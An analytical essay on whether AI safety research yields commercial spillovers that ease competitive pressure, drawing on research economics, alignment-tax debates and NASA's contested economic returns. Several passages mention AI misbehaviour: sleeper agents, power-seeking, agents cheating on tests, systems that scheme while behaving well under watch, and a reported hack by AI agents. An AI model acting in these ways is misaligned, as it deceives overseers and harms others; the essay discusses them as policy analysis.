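# Do safety-motivated research programs produce commercial spillovers that ease competitive pressure?

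## What spillovers are and how they could ease competition

People who set out to solve one problem often produce something useful for another. Economists call this extra benefit a spillover, and have long studied it to work out how much research governments should pay for. The idea has a newer use in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies compete hard and engineers who spend time making a system safe have less time to make it sell. If safety research reliably yielded things that customers would pay for, companies would have a selfish reason to do it, and competition would discourage it less.

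Suppose a company has a new AI model almost ready and one month of its engineers' time to assign. The engineers can look for dangerous behavior and train it out of the model, or they can make the model faster and connect it to software that customers already use. A rival ships its own model next week. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark describe a similar situation in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), where a firm knows that it has not tested its image-recognition model properly but releases it anyway for fear that a competitor will get to the market first. Each firm might prefer that every firm test, but many believe they can't risk testing while others ship. The competitive pressure on a firm is the market position it expects to lose by spending more on safety than its rivals do.

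Now suppose the month of safety work also produces a tool for finding ordinary bugs, and customers will pay for a model with fewer bugs. The company then loses less by spending the month on safety than it seemed to. Whether the difference is large enough to change its decision depends on who gets the benefit.

### What counts as a spillover

A spillover here means a benefit of research other than the one it was funded to produce. The bug-finding tool qualifies because the company was paying for safety. Economists usually define spillovers by who benefits. *Economic Analysis of Research Spillovers* (Jaffe 1996), written for a US government program that subsidized industrial research, defines a spillover as a benefit that reaches anyone other than the party doing the research. Under that definition, the tool counts only to the extent that customers or other firms gain from it. The difference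 matters here because a benefit to the firm itself is the one most likely to change the firm's decisions.

The private return on research is what the firm that does it earns, and the social return is what everyone gains, including that firm and its rivals. Jaffe calls the difference the spillover gap. The captured return is the part of a commercial benefit that the firm keeps its rivals from getting, and it can be small even when the invention is a great success. Jaffe gives the example of the CAT scanner, whose inventor did not last long in the market because other firms sold improved versions. According to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*, the original inventor usually gets between a third and a half of an innovation's total economic benefit, and other businesses and users get the rest.

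People use "spillover" for at least three things, and only some of them are relevant to a firm's choice between safety and product work.

- The firm gets a better product of its own. This can raise its profit directly, though it seldom keeps the whole gain. As Jaffe points out, competition passes part of the benefit to customers through lower prices or higher quality, and the more competitive the market, the larger that part is. So the firms under the most pressure may also keep the least.
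- Other people use the knowledge. They read the papers, take the product apart or hire the researchers. Even a failure can help them, because a firm that abandons a line of research saves its rivals the expense of trying it.
- The spending itself creates demand. A research program pays salaries and buys equipment, and the people who receive the money spend it again. Hertzfeld, in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, reviewed economic studies of the US space agency NASA and found these effects much like those of any other government outlay or a tax cut. They also stop when the spending stops, whereas new knowledge remains.

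This last kind of demand doesn't help the company in the example. Hiring more safety testers benefits the testers' landlords, but the company is still a week behind its rival.

Much of the historical evidence on spillovers comes from mission-driven research programs, which funders set up to reach a goal, such as a Moon landing or a safer reactor, rather than to earn a profit. Such programs have produced things of commercial value. The National Academies' *Economic Perspectives on Public Support for Research* (1999) lists the Global Positioning System and the basic protocols of the internet among the examples. According to the same report, a by-product can be treated as a free extra only if the program was worth its cost for its own sake. Otherwise, one has to ask whether a direct search for the same product would have been cheaper and quicker.

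That leaves additionality, the extent to which funded work would not have happened without the funding. Jaffe argued that the subsidy program he was writing for had to increase social returns beyond what would have come about anyway. Showing that industrial research has spillovers was not enough, because tax breaks and other agencies already supported such research. The same test applies to a company that points to the profits from its safety research, since those profits are not additional if the company would have done the work anyway.

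### Why firms do too little of it

The standard argument that firms underinvest in research goes back to two economists who worked at or with the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, around 1960. The first was Richard Nelson, who published a paper on the economics of basic science in 1959. Basic research makes later inventions possible, and the abstract to his later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* describes the range of those inventions as "unpredictable, but often large". A firm that pays for such research cannot count on the results being useful in its own line of business.

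Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, generalized the argument. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. A buyer cannot tell what it is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it at little or no cost. The inventor can keep it secret and use it in his own products, but using it reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take more of it with them. Patents prevent only some of this loss. Arrow gives the example of someone who finds by elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat. To capture the full value of the discovery, the inventor would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance and everyone who tests related metals because of the discovery, which no workable patent law could make possible.

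Leakage was one of Arrow's three reasons for expecting too little research. Another was risk. Nobody can predict what research will find, and nobody will insure it, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. The third was that information costs the same to produce however many people use it. Ideally everyone would have it for the cost of passing it on, but then the inventor would earn nothing. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research.

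When rivals free-ride on a discovery, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes, more people benefit from it, so the social return rises. The inventor's profit doesn't change if the people who pick up the knowledge work in another industry, but if they are competitors, Jaffe notes, they use it to take the inventor's customers, and the private return falls while the social return rises. Safety research at an AI company faces this risk because the firms best placed to use its results sell competing models.

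Competition does not necessarily discourage research. Leaving spillovers aside, Arrow compared an inventor who licenses a cost-saving method to a competitive industry with a monopolist who invents for himself. Suppose the method cuts the cost of a unit from $10 to $8, and the competitive industry sells 100 units at $10. The inventor can charge a royalty of $2 a unit and collect $200. A monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, so he might sell only 60 units even after the invention, and he would then gain less than $120. The inventor who licenses to the competitive industry therefore has more reason to invent, but only if he can collect his royalty.

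Economists in this tradition accept that firms do some research without public money, but the National Academies' economists stress that firms will do too little basic research. They also describe cases where firms spend too much. A firm may spend heavily on a product that is barely better than a rival's, because a small improvement can win the rival's whole market. Jaffe gives the example of the ulcer drug Zantac, which had somewhat fewer side effects than the earlier Tagamet and earned large profits, a good part of them at Tagamet's expense. Likewise, being six months ahead with new software can be worth far more to the firm than the earlier date is worth to its customers. Economists still expect too little research overall. But for the company with a month to assign, both errors favor product work, because the market is liable to overpay for it and underpay for safety work.

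Almost half a century later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, thought that he and Arrow had both treated uncertainty too neatly. In many cases the people involved had not imagined the path that research would take, let alone put a probability on it. This is a problem for the hope that spillovers will ease competitive pressure, because firms make decisions based on what they expect. A benefit that nobody foresaw may be very large and still have played no part in the decision to do the research.

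Safety research is also harder to profit from than most research, because its main benefit is preventing harm, and much of that harm would have fallen on people other than the firm and its customers. When buyers bear the risk themselves, the market gives firms some incentive to make products safe. People would not pay much for a car without working brakes, as an OpenAI paper observes. But if a criminal uses an AI model to empty someone's bank account, the victim may never have bought anything from the company that made the model. Jaffe lists inoculation among the activities that markets undersupply for a similar reason, since people who get the injection also protect others, who pay nothing for it.

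Some invented numbers show how the two gaps add up. Let C be the profit that the company gives up by spending the month on safety, B the total commercial benefit of the safety work, and H the expected harm that the work prevents. The company captures a share s of B, and would itself have borne a share e of H. It gains from the safety month if

sB + eH > C,

while everyone together gains if B + H > C. (Using the same C in both lines is generous to the product work, if much of the lost profit would only have come out of a rival's sales.) Let C be $10 million, B $12 million and H $20 million, and let the company bear a quarter of the harm. The social gain is $32 million for a cost of $10 million. With no commercial benefit at all, the company would get $5 million from the safety month and would do the product work. If it captures a third of B, it gets $9 million and still does the product work.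 If it captures half, it gets $11 million and the safety work wins. The same research, with the same spillover, changes the decision in one case and not in the other.

### Alignment taxes and alignment windfalls

AI researchers have their own terms for this trade-off. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the alignment tax is the disadvantage of doing that work compared with building a less safe system. According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the phrase first appears in a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

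Writers use "tax" in two senses, which can lead them to misunderstand each other. Wiktionary's definition covers only abilities that a system loses when its developers align it. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, also includes developers' time and extra computing. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separates a performance tax (the model gets worse at something), a development tax (money and effort) and a time-to-deployment tax (delay). A month of safety testing might leave the model as capable as before, and so carry no tax in the narrow sense, but delay its release by a month while a rival signs up customers.

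Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he added that the products differed in other ways. Competition makes the problem worse, but he noted that even a company with no competitors would dislike these taxes, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay means lost sales.

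According to the Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax*, Christiano thought people could respond to the tax either by finding the will to pay it or by doing research that lowers it. The hope for spillovers is that some of this research goes further and makes alignment profitable. In *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a writer at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, defines an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects both to help with alignment and to raise its profit over the next three to twelve months. Others call this a negative tax, as in AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). The standard example is preference training, which trains a model on human judgments of its answers. In the Elicit essay's account, companies look for profit among the methods they know about, so discovering and publicizing a windfall can change what they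 build.

"Windfall" is a narrower term than "spillover", because safety research that pays off only after five years, or that mostly enriches a rival, has a spillover but gives the firm no windfall. A windfall from one method also does not mean that safe systems are cheaper than dangerous ones overall. A technique can make today's models safer and more useful even if the easiest way to build a much more powerful system is still unsafe.

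### From a saleable result to less pressure

Safety research can ease competition through its commercial returns only if four steps succeed in sequence. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

1. The research yields something that customers will pay for. Much of it may not. The Elicit essay itself counts adversarial robustness as a tax: training an image-recognition model to withstand hostile inputs often takes more data, and can make the model worse on everyday pictures.

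2. The firm that paid for the research captures enough of the benefit. Secrecy can raise its share, and the Elicit essay expects startups that find a windfall to keep quiet about it. But then their rivals carry on with the less safe method. Arrow saw the same conflict in all research: the better an inventor is at keeping the value of a discovery, the less use everyone else makes of it.

3. The return leads to safety spending that would not otherwise have happened. In the numerical example, a company that stood to bear 60% of the harm would get $12 million from the safety month before selling anything, and would do the work with or without a commercial benefit. A company can also move money from safety work that does not sell to safety work that does, and leave the total where it was. And if all it wants is the bug-finding tool, it can tell its engineers to build the tool and skip the rest.

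4. The pressure to cut corners falls. Extra safety spending does not guarantee this. Next month the company may face a choice between product work and a safety test that no customer will ever pay for, with the same rival a week ahead. If the rival has copied the bug-finding tool in the meantime, both firms have better products and neither can better afford to wait.

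## The main answers and where they disagree

Some safety research earns money. Few people in this debate deny that, but they disagree about its effects. Some think profitable safety methods can make the whole industry safer. Others think companies already do the safety work that pays, so anyone who funds more of it mostly saves them money. A third group thinks profitable safety research increases the danger because it speeds up every company, including the reckless ones.

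### Making safety the profitable choice

The 2024 Elicit essay on alignment windfalls argues that startups collectively try a great many ways to make money from a technology, including legally doubtful ones that a large company would avoid. Perhaps nine in ten fail, but there are enough of them to keep the search broad, and they search unusually hard in AI because the potential rewards are so large. Some company will gain an advantage by dropping any safety measure that costs money without improving the product, while other firms will copy one that does improve it.

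On this view, asking companies to care more about safety does little, particularly as the writer expected later entrants to be less careful than existing ones. Changing companies' financial incentives would work better. Regulators can make unsafe methods expensive, and public opinion can reward safe ones, as it did when Volvo spent decades advertising its crumple zones and airbags. However, the writer thought too few people worried about AI for public opinion to have this effect yet.

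However, the search covers only the methods companies know about, and the writer thought companies knew of few. Startups pursue whatever looks promising for the next month or two, and academics, who have more freedom to explore, often lack the data and computing power. There may therefore be safe and profitable methods that nobody has tried, and companies could adopt them without changing their motives.

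Elicit's own example is factored cognition, breaking a hard question into small ones that a model can answer separately. If a user wants to know whether a drug works, the software might find the trials, extract each result and combine them, as in a systematic review. A person can check each step, which is harder when one large model produces the whole answer at once. Elicit's users stake their reputations on the answers, so the writer argued that, for Elicit, building a truthful system and building a valuable one were the same job. The writer had an interest in this conclusion, since the essay presents the company's own product as the best windfall available. It gives no sales figures to show how much customers pay for the checkable steps.

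AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment research team, made a bolder claim the same year. Its researchers assumed that companies would keep building more powerful AI, because so much money was at stake. They therefore hoped for a method that would make a system safe and also improve it so much that competitors would have to adopt it. Preference training was their main existing example. They also liked training that rewards each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer, and cited OpenAI's o1 models as the best evidence that this improves both safety and ability. A reader pointed out that OpenAI's public documentation didn't confirm that it had trained o1 this way.

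Before writing the essay, AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. They generally rejected the claims that alignment and capability research are mutually exclusive and that nobody should do alignment research with some chance of advancing capabilities. They also overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capability work. Rejecting these claims is weaker support than it seems, because both were extreme. Someone who worries a great deal about speeding up AI can still reject a ban on all research that might do so.

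Some readers doubted that the tax was negative. Preference training usually teaches a model both to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. One critic expected that training only for helpfulness would produce an even more capable model. If so, the refusal training does carry a tax, but the gains from the helpfulness training hide it. AE Studio's researchers partly agreed and replied that they were looking for methods that inherently improve both safety and ability, so that a company can't get one without the other. Preference training does not clearly meet that standard.

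In early 2025 AE Studio took its case to policymakers in Washington, many of whom were wary of anything that might slow American companies down. It compared alignment to solar power, which many people had dismissed as an expensive luxury. Solar panels cost $100 a watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, so buyers who care nothing about the climate choose them to save money. AE Studio attributed the fall in price to deliberate research, policy support and growing scale, which makes the comparison an argument for subsidy as much as for markets. It asked for government money for neglected alignment research, the field in which it works. The comparison is weakened by the fact that an AI company may well be able to keep the part of an alignment method that sells and drop the rest, whereas anyone who buys a solar panel also gets the low emissions.

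AE Studio supported the 2025 essay with ten recent papers whose techniques, often described as safety measures, had improved performance. Several of them have a model check or criticize an answer before anyone relies on it. The list is decent evidence that safety research overlaps with research that improves performance, but much weaker evidence that safety funding caused the gains, because companies would want more accurate answers whether or not anyone called the work alignment.

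Other people want to sell safety directly. Two advocates of safety startups argued in 2026 that a researcher who publishes a paper needs an AI company to read it and act, whereas a firm selling a monitoring tool only needs a customer with a budget. Once such a tool is on the market, a government can require companies to use it. Startups can also raise far more money than grantmakers provide. By the advocates' figures, venture capitalists put about $190 billion into AI in 2025, and one startup raised $180 million in a single round, roughly what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. A company can also tell from its sales whether anybody wants its work, while a grant-funded project can spend years on the wrong problem before anyone notices.

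Some argue that firms other than the frontier companies matter too. A request to an AI system passes through several firms' software before and after it reaches the model, and each firm could add a check. Similarly, a card payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, any of which can stop a fraud.

One advocate was building an AI safety company and the other had helped start an incubator for such companies, so both had an interest in the conclusion. Critics reply that customers mostly pay for what improves their own lives, so strong sales may be evidence that a company is moving fast, but not that it's moving in the right direction. The advocates grant that market incentives distort research, but think the need to please grantmakers and publish at prestigious conferences distorts it too.

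### Safety work that companies would do anyway

According to an argument from September 2026, safety research benefits companies commercially, but funding it from outside does not increase the total amount done. The research protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn just as much in capability research. If a charity pays for some of the same safety work, the company cuts its own safety budget by the same amount and spends the savings elsewhere, probably on developing capabilities faster.

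A little algebra shows when this is right. Let E be the amount of commercially useful safety work that gets done, a the amount that one dollar buys, V′(E) the profit from one more unit of it, and r the profit from one more dollar of capability research. The company stops spending on safety when

a × V′(E) = r.

A donation changes none of a, V′ or r, so the company still wants the same E but pays for less of it. A discovery, however, changes a. The table uses invented numbers. It sets V′(E) = (200 − E)/100, with E in millions of dollars' worth of work at the original price, and starts with a and r both equal to 1.

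| Case | Safety work done (E) | Company's safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | $100 million |
| Outsiders donate 20 units of work | 100 | $80 million |
| A discovery doubles what a dollar buys | 150 | $75 million |
| The same discovery also doubles the return on capability research | 100 | $50 million |

The donated work does no good, while the discovery raises the amount of safety work by half even though the company spends less. So the equilibrium argument is a strong objection to paying for more of what companies already do, but a weaker objection to looking for methods they haven't thought of. But in the last row, the discovery also makes capability research more profitable, and the gain disappears.

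The September argument came with exceptions. Some companies may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. Researchers who care about catastrophic risk may also do a job better than the people who would otherwise be hired, who might hide a problem instead of fixing it. And outsiders can still add to the total amount of safety work by funding research that companies don't want. This last exception may be shrinking, because the research has moved closer to the companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI companies, and non-profits with more money than universities, increasingly do the work of making AI models safe.

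Advocates of safety startups reject the equilibrium argument's assumption that somebody will do profitable work as soon as it becomes profitable. They point out that people had been paying online since the 1990s, but nobody built a payment service that programmers found easy to use until Stripe in 2010. Getting a safety tool six months earlier might matter a good deal if AI is advancing quickly. The equilibrium argument is strongest for safety work that companies already know is worth having, such as training a model not to take harmful actions.

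Its second part is about accidents. When an AI system does something alarming, companies, governments and the public become more worried and put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the number of alarming events, so people relax and the effort falls again, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. A charity that pays to prevent alarming events may achieve nothing, because it also removes everyone else's reason to act.

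In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Joe Benton, 2026) lists the attack among a growing number of worrying real-world incidents. According to the September argument, the attack made safety and security work commercially more attractive to every AI company, and another shock might push governments into regulation or even a treaty. Research that makes today's systems look well behaved could therefore be slightly harmful, as long as those systems are too weak to take over the world. Restraints become essential once systems could take over without them. The writer who made this argument recommended funding policy advocacy and research on how to verify a treaty. That writer had no safety product to sell but offered to put donors in touch with acquaintances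 who do such advocacy.

This second part depends heavily on politics. A government may respond to a disaster with the wrong law or none, and by then people have already been harmed. Nobody can be sure when systems pass from harmless to dangerous. The writer admitted not knowing how long companies need to put restraints in place, so it is hard to say when they should start. The part about budgets doesn't depend on the political response or the timing.

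If the saleable safety work will get done anyway, the unsaleable work is what matters, and several people suspect it includes most of the work that bears on catastrophe. A company that stops its chatbot from making racist remarks keeps much of the benefit, since few firms can build a comparable chatbot and the fix may not carry over to other kinds of AI. Theoretical research on how very powerful agents make decisions would, if it succeeded, apply to a wide range of systems that don't exist yet. Every developer could use it and none needs it now, and Arrow expected markets to do worst in that situation. The Elicit essay concedes much of this. Its examples of taxes include detecting sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until something sets them off, and preventing AI systems from seeking power, since power-seeking systems may be worth more in the short term.

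The opposing view is that businesses also need the deeper kind of safety. Much of the money in AI may come from agents that do office work with little supervision. No firm wants such an agent to leak private data or write code that cheats on its tests, and scheming against its owner is a worse form of the same defect. But customers can reject a product only for defects they notice. A scheming system would try to behave well while it was being watched, so it would sell as well as an honest one until it started to misbehave.

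### How profitable safety research could raise the risk

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that a lot of well-meant alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because it makes AI systems easier to sell to businesses and armies. He thinks the danger lies in the power these systems give people, even if the systems stay under human control. For example, a superhuman AI that obeys its owner could still help a doomsday cult design a virus.

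With the points that other critics have added, the argument has four premises.

1. Safety research that makes AI more obedient or reliable also makes it more useful, which attracts customers and investment.

2. The methods spread. Nielsen thinks that developers can easily use the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones at lower cost, and gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, since its models appeared to have few or no safeguards against biological weapons.

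3. A reckless company takes the parts that improve its product and leaves out the safeguards that don't pay.

4. Every company therefore reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, with less time for the safety research that nobody buys.

If all four are true, a safety researcher can make one company's model safer and still raise the risk to everyone.

People have argued most about the first premise, with preference training as the test case. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He wrote that other methods worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would increasingly have adopted preference training without him. He expected safety research as a whole to contribute only a small part of capability progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to advance capabilities. He estimated, in what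 he called a wild guess, that his work on early language models and preference training had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this hard to square with ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation. He thought preference training was almost the only thing that separated ChatGPT from the earlier GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and he guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Nor did he accept that others would have done the same work, because no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own system for preference training. (He left out Anthropic, as many of its staff had come from OpenAI.)

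Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had made it a conversational assistant that anybody could use, when most people had no idea how good language models had become. He argued that training on examples of good conversation would have had much the same effect, and that people would have discovered how good the models were eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that if one credits preference training with $10 billion, and then credits Google's decisions, Microsoft's investment and the design of the models on the same scale, the total is many times the investment that actually took place. That is a good reason to distrust Habryka's figure, but it doesn't show that the true figure is small, and Christiano's estimate of a few days is also a guess.

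Christiano also disputed the fourth premise, arguing that if safety researchers avoid useful work to slow things down, people will underestimate AI for longer and then catch up suddenly. He would prefer the first training runs of a transformative system to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because that leaves less room for a rapid jump in spending afterward. He also expected most of the valuable safety research to happen once researchers can study how nearly dangerous systems fail. He compared keeping AI unhelpful in order to delay it to opposing a simpler tax code so that the public will keep hating taxes.

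A separate argument from 2026 leads to a similar conclusion. Its premises are that more capable companies improve faster, that cautious companies develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones, that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that without regulation only cautious companies will adopt the safeguards researchers develop. Each new safeguard then slows the cautious companies and leaves the reckless ones further ahead. Its proponent thought the second premise was perhaps the weakest. An alignment windfall would be an exception to that premise, since it leaves its user no worse off overall, and reckless companies would adopt it too.

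Together, these arguments pose a dilemma for safety researchers, because careful companies fall behind if they adopt a costly safeguard, while everybody adopts a profitable one and the race speeds up. AE Studio answers that a profitable safety method can replace a more dangerous one. It argues that companies will pursue better performance anyway, so it is better for them to get it from a method that also makes the system safer. This works if the safer method replaces one that would have improved performance about as much. If companies use both, the gain in safety has to be weighed against the extra speed.

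Safety research might also lead companies to release systems they would otherwise have held back. For example, few people would buy a house-cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby, so its maker has to fix that problem before selling it. This is dangerous if the company accepts more risk than the public would because it bears only part of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will release a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 8%, while the public would want it below 1%. If research reduces the chance from 12% to 6%, the company releases the system, and the public faces a 6% risk it would have avoided without the research. If the company would have released the system at 12% anyway, the research halves the risk. The effect of the research therefore depends in large part on whether safety problems stop companies from releasing systems. Some people think AI's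 unreliability, including its misbehavior, is one of the few things still holding companies back. Others doubt this because companies justify racing by citing money and national security, and rarely cite progress in alignment.

Another worry is that safety teams improve a company's reputation for safety more than its actual safety, and so weaken public support for restricting it. The essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* opposes such work at AI companies. A careers adviser replied that safety research there is not harmful on balance, and that even a job outside safety at such a company can be the best step for some people.

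Economists have begun to model the overlap between safety and capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modeled an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed. In one version, the lab has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes ahead at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%. With a starting risk of 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan also found that the lab loses little by committing to a fixed share of safety research before anyone knows how well the research will work, except when safety work also advances capability. This exception bears directly on the dispute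 because advocates of negative alignment taxes hope for such a spillover.

### The cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change somebody's mind, and this debate has at least four.

People who hope for windfalls from safety research and people who fear that it speeds up the race both need spillovers to be large. Christiano's defense of his work rests partly on their being small. Evidence of small spillovers would therefore weaken both the hope and the fear, and leave the equilibrium argument stronger than either. Older programs can help show how large spillovers are, provided the evidence separates what a program added from what people would have invented without it.

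*AI safety has 12 months left* argues that the safety movement's one real commercial lever was the bet that users, regulators and investors would care about a company's focus on safety, and that the movement has lost that bet. But a customer who doesn't care about safety as such may still pay for an agent that follows instructions and keeps information confidential, so the research behind that agent can still make money. It is harder to say how much that research reduces catastrophic risk, because customers reward only the behavior they can see.

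All sides care who profits from safety research, but they want different outcomes. In the Elicit argument, competitors should copy a safe method, though a company has less reason to fund further research if its discoveries are easy to copy. In the argument about reckless companies, copying is the danger. In the equilibrium argument, outsiders who publish useful safety research save money for every company that reads it, and some of those companies may spend the savings on capabilities.

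The last question is whether spillovers change how companies behave. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders told Axios the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Both statements fit the equilibrium argument, in which companies stop spending on safety when it stops being profitable, long before the public would want them to. They also fit Elicit's view that the best windfalls have not yet been found, so they don't help decide between the two. Better evidence would be a company that made money from a safety method and, because of that, delayed a release or funded safety research with no expected customer.

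## The space program: claimed and measured returns

People who argue that large research missions pay for themselves usually point to the Moon landings. Congress set up NASA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and in 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to putting a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA took 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, and at its peak the space race employed more than 400,000 people. If mission-driven research reliably brought large benefits to the rest of the economy, some sign of them should appear in the national statistics for a program of this size. Several studies in the 1970s reported such benefits, but economists who checked those studies, or returned to the question with better data, found much less.

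### The returns claimed in the 1970s

The Midwest Research Institute made the first estimate for the whole economy in 1971. According to Hertzfeld, its researchers took the growth in national productivity and subtracted the part that labor and capital could explain. They then subtracted the effects of changes in education, health, working hours and the scale of production, and credited the rest to research. They estimated that the $29 billion NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, which is about $7 for every dollar, or 33% a year.

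The institute's researchers estimated the return on all American research, public and private, and gave NASA a share in proportion to its spending. They never measured the return on NASA's research separately, so they were assuming that a dollar spent on a lunar lander earned as much as a dollar spent on a new plastic. They also assumed that research stays useful for 18 years and then has no further effect. They were more modest about their results than the people who later quoted them. In a passage reproduced in *NASA's Economic Impact* (Cowing, 2010), they wrote that they were "as yet, unable to fully measure" what the technology was worth.

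NASA then hired Chase Econometric Associates, a forecasting firm, to estimate the return again. *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (Evans 1976), the firm's final report, put it at 43% a year. Unlike the Midwest researchers, Evans tried to isolate the effect of NASA's own spending.

He began by estimating how fast technology was improving. He took the growth in what the economy could produce at full capacity and subtracted the part due to a larger labor force and more capital. To use invented numbers, if capacity grew by 4% in a year and extra workers and machines accounted for 2.5 points of that, he would estimate that technology had improved by 1.5%. Economists call this remainder the residual, and it includes new technology and everything else they haven't measured.

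Next he ran a regression, a statistical procedure that finds how much weight to give each of several possible causes. Using data for 1960 to 1974, he got

γ = −1.81 + 0.426N + 0.074R + 0.031M − 0.157U,

where γ is the rate of technological progress. N is NASA's research spending over the previous several years as a share of national output, and R is everyone else's. M tracks the shift toward high-technology industries, and U measures how close the economy was to full capacity.

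Finally, Evans fed the result into Chase's model of the whole US economy. In that model, higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so people can afford more and demand rises to meet the new supply. He simulated an extra $1 billion a year for NASA (in 1958 prices) from 1975 through 1984. By 1984 in the simulation, output was $23 billion higher, consumer prices were 2% lower and there were 800,000 more jobs.

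People have quoted several numbers from this study as if they were interchangeable. The 43% is the return on a single extra $1 billion spent in 1975, which adds nothing to output until 1979 and then builds up to $4.26 billion a year from 1984 onward. Evans got 38% without assuming that the gain lasts forever. Hertzfeld also reports a ratio of 14 to 1, which probably comes from Evans's estimate that, after ten years of spending an extra $1 billion a year, productivity gains alone would raise output by $14 billion a year. If so, the ratio compares one year's added output with one year's spending and leaves out the previous nine years of spending. Adding up the simulated gains over the decade gives $83 billion for $10 billion spent, or about 8 to 1.

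In the regression, the weight on NASA's research is almost six times the weight on all other research. NASA estimated that about 91% of its budget went to development, mostly engineering and building space vehicles, and about 9% to basic research. It would be surprising if that work had raised the productivity of American farms, factories and shops almost six times as much as companies' research aimed at them.

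### Checking the figures

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Chase study at the request of Senator William Proxmire. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) accepted the study as useful exploratory work but concluded that Chase had not convincingly proved that the benefits were as large as stated. Of the claimed $23 billion gain, $21 billion came from better technology and productivity, and only about $2 billion came from the ordinary stimulus of higher government spending. About nine-tenths of the claim therefore depended on the regression, which the auditors found unstable.

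Chase had only 15 years of data. According to Hertzfeld, it tried about 60 versions of the equation and picked the one that seemed best, without clearly documenting how it chose. Evans thought the 60 versions strengthened his case, because his general conclusions held even in the least favorable one. But every version used much the same 15 years, in which NASA's spending rose and fell only once. It peaked in the mid-1960s and had fallen by more than half by the mid-1970s, when productivity growth was also weak. Any other variable that rose and fell at about the same time would have fitted nearly as well.

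In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the analysis with a longer run of data. Chase could not reproduce the original exactly because statisticians had since revised all the series. It also found that some of the original variables did not measure what they were supposed to. This time the estimated effect of NASA's research on productivity was not statistically different from zero.

NASA had also asked the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to study the returns to research industry by industry. The bureau found returns of 15% to 30% on private research and 0% to 5% on government research. NASA's research had a positive effect on productivity in 3 industries, no clear effect in 16 and a negative effect in 33. The negative results are unlikely to mean that the space program made those industries less productive. The bureau thought the period was too short and that NASA's spending might be a better measure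 of government demand than of new knowledge.

Hertzfeld did not doubt that NASA's research had raised productivity in the long run, but he objected to the method used to measure the effect. NASA's research spending was about 0.25% of national output, which is less than the error in measuring national output, so the method could not detect its effects. The same problem applies to the 1980 result, which therefore can't show that the research had no benefit. We can conclude only that the 43% figure had no reliable evidence behind it.

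The European Space Agency had a team from a university in Strasbourg interview its contractors instead of using national statistics. In 1978 the team reported that the firms had gained benefits worth 2.7 times the value of their contracts. This ratio is closer to the private return that matters to a company choosing between safety and product work. Only 22% of the benefit came from new technology. The largest part, 35%, came from a more skilled workforce, which firms could easily move to other projects. However, the contractors estimated their own gains and had to forecast the last few years of them. The team also left out much of the effect on competitors and did not consider the ratio a complete return on investment, though later writers used it as one.

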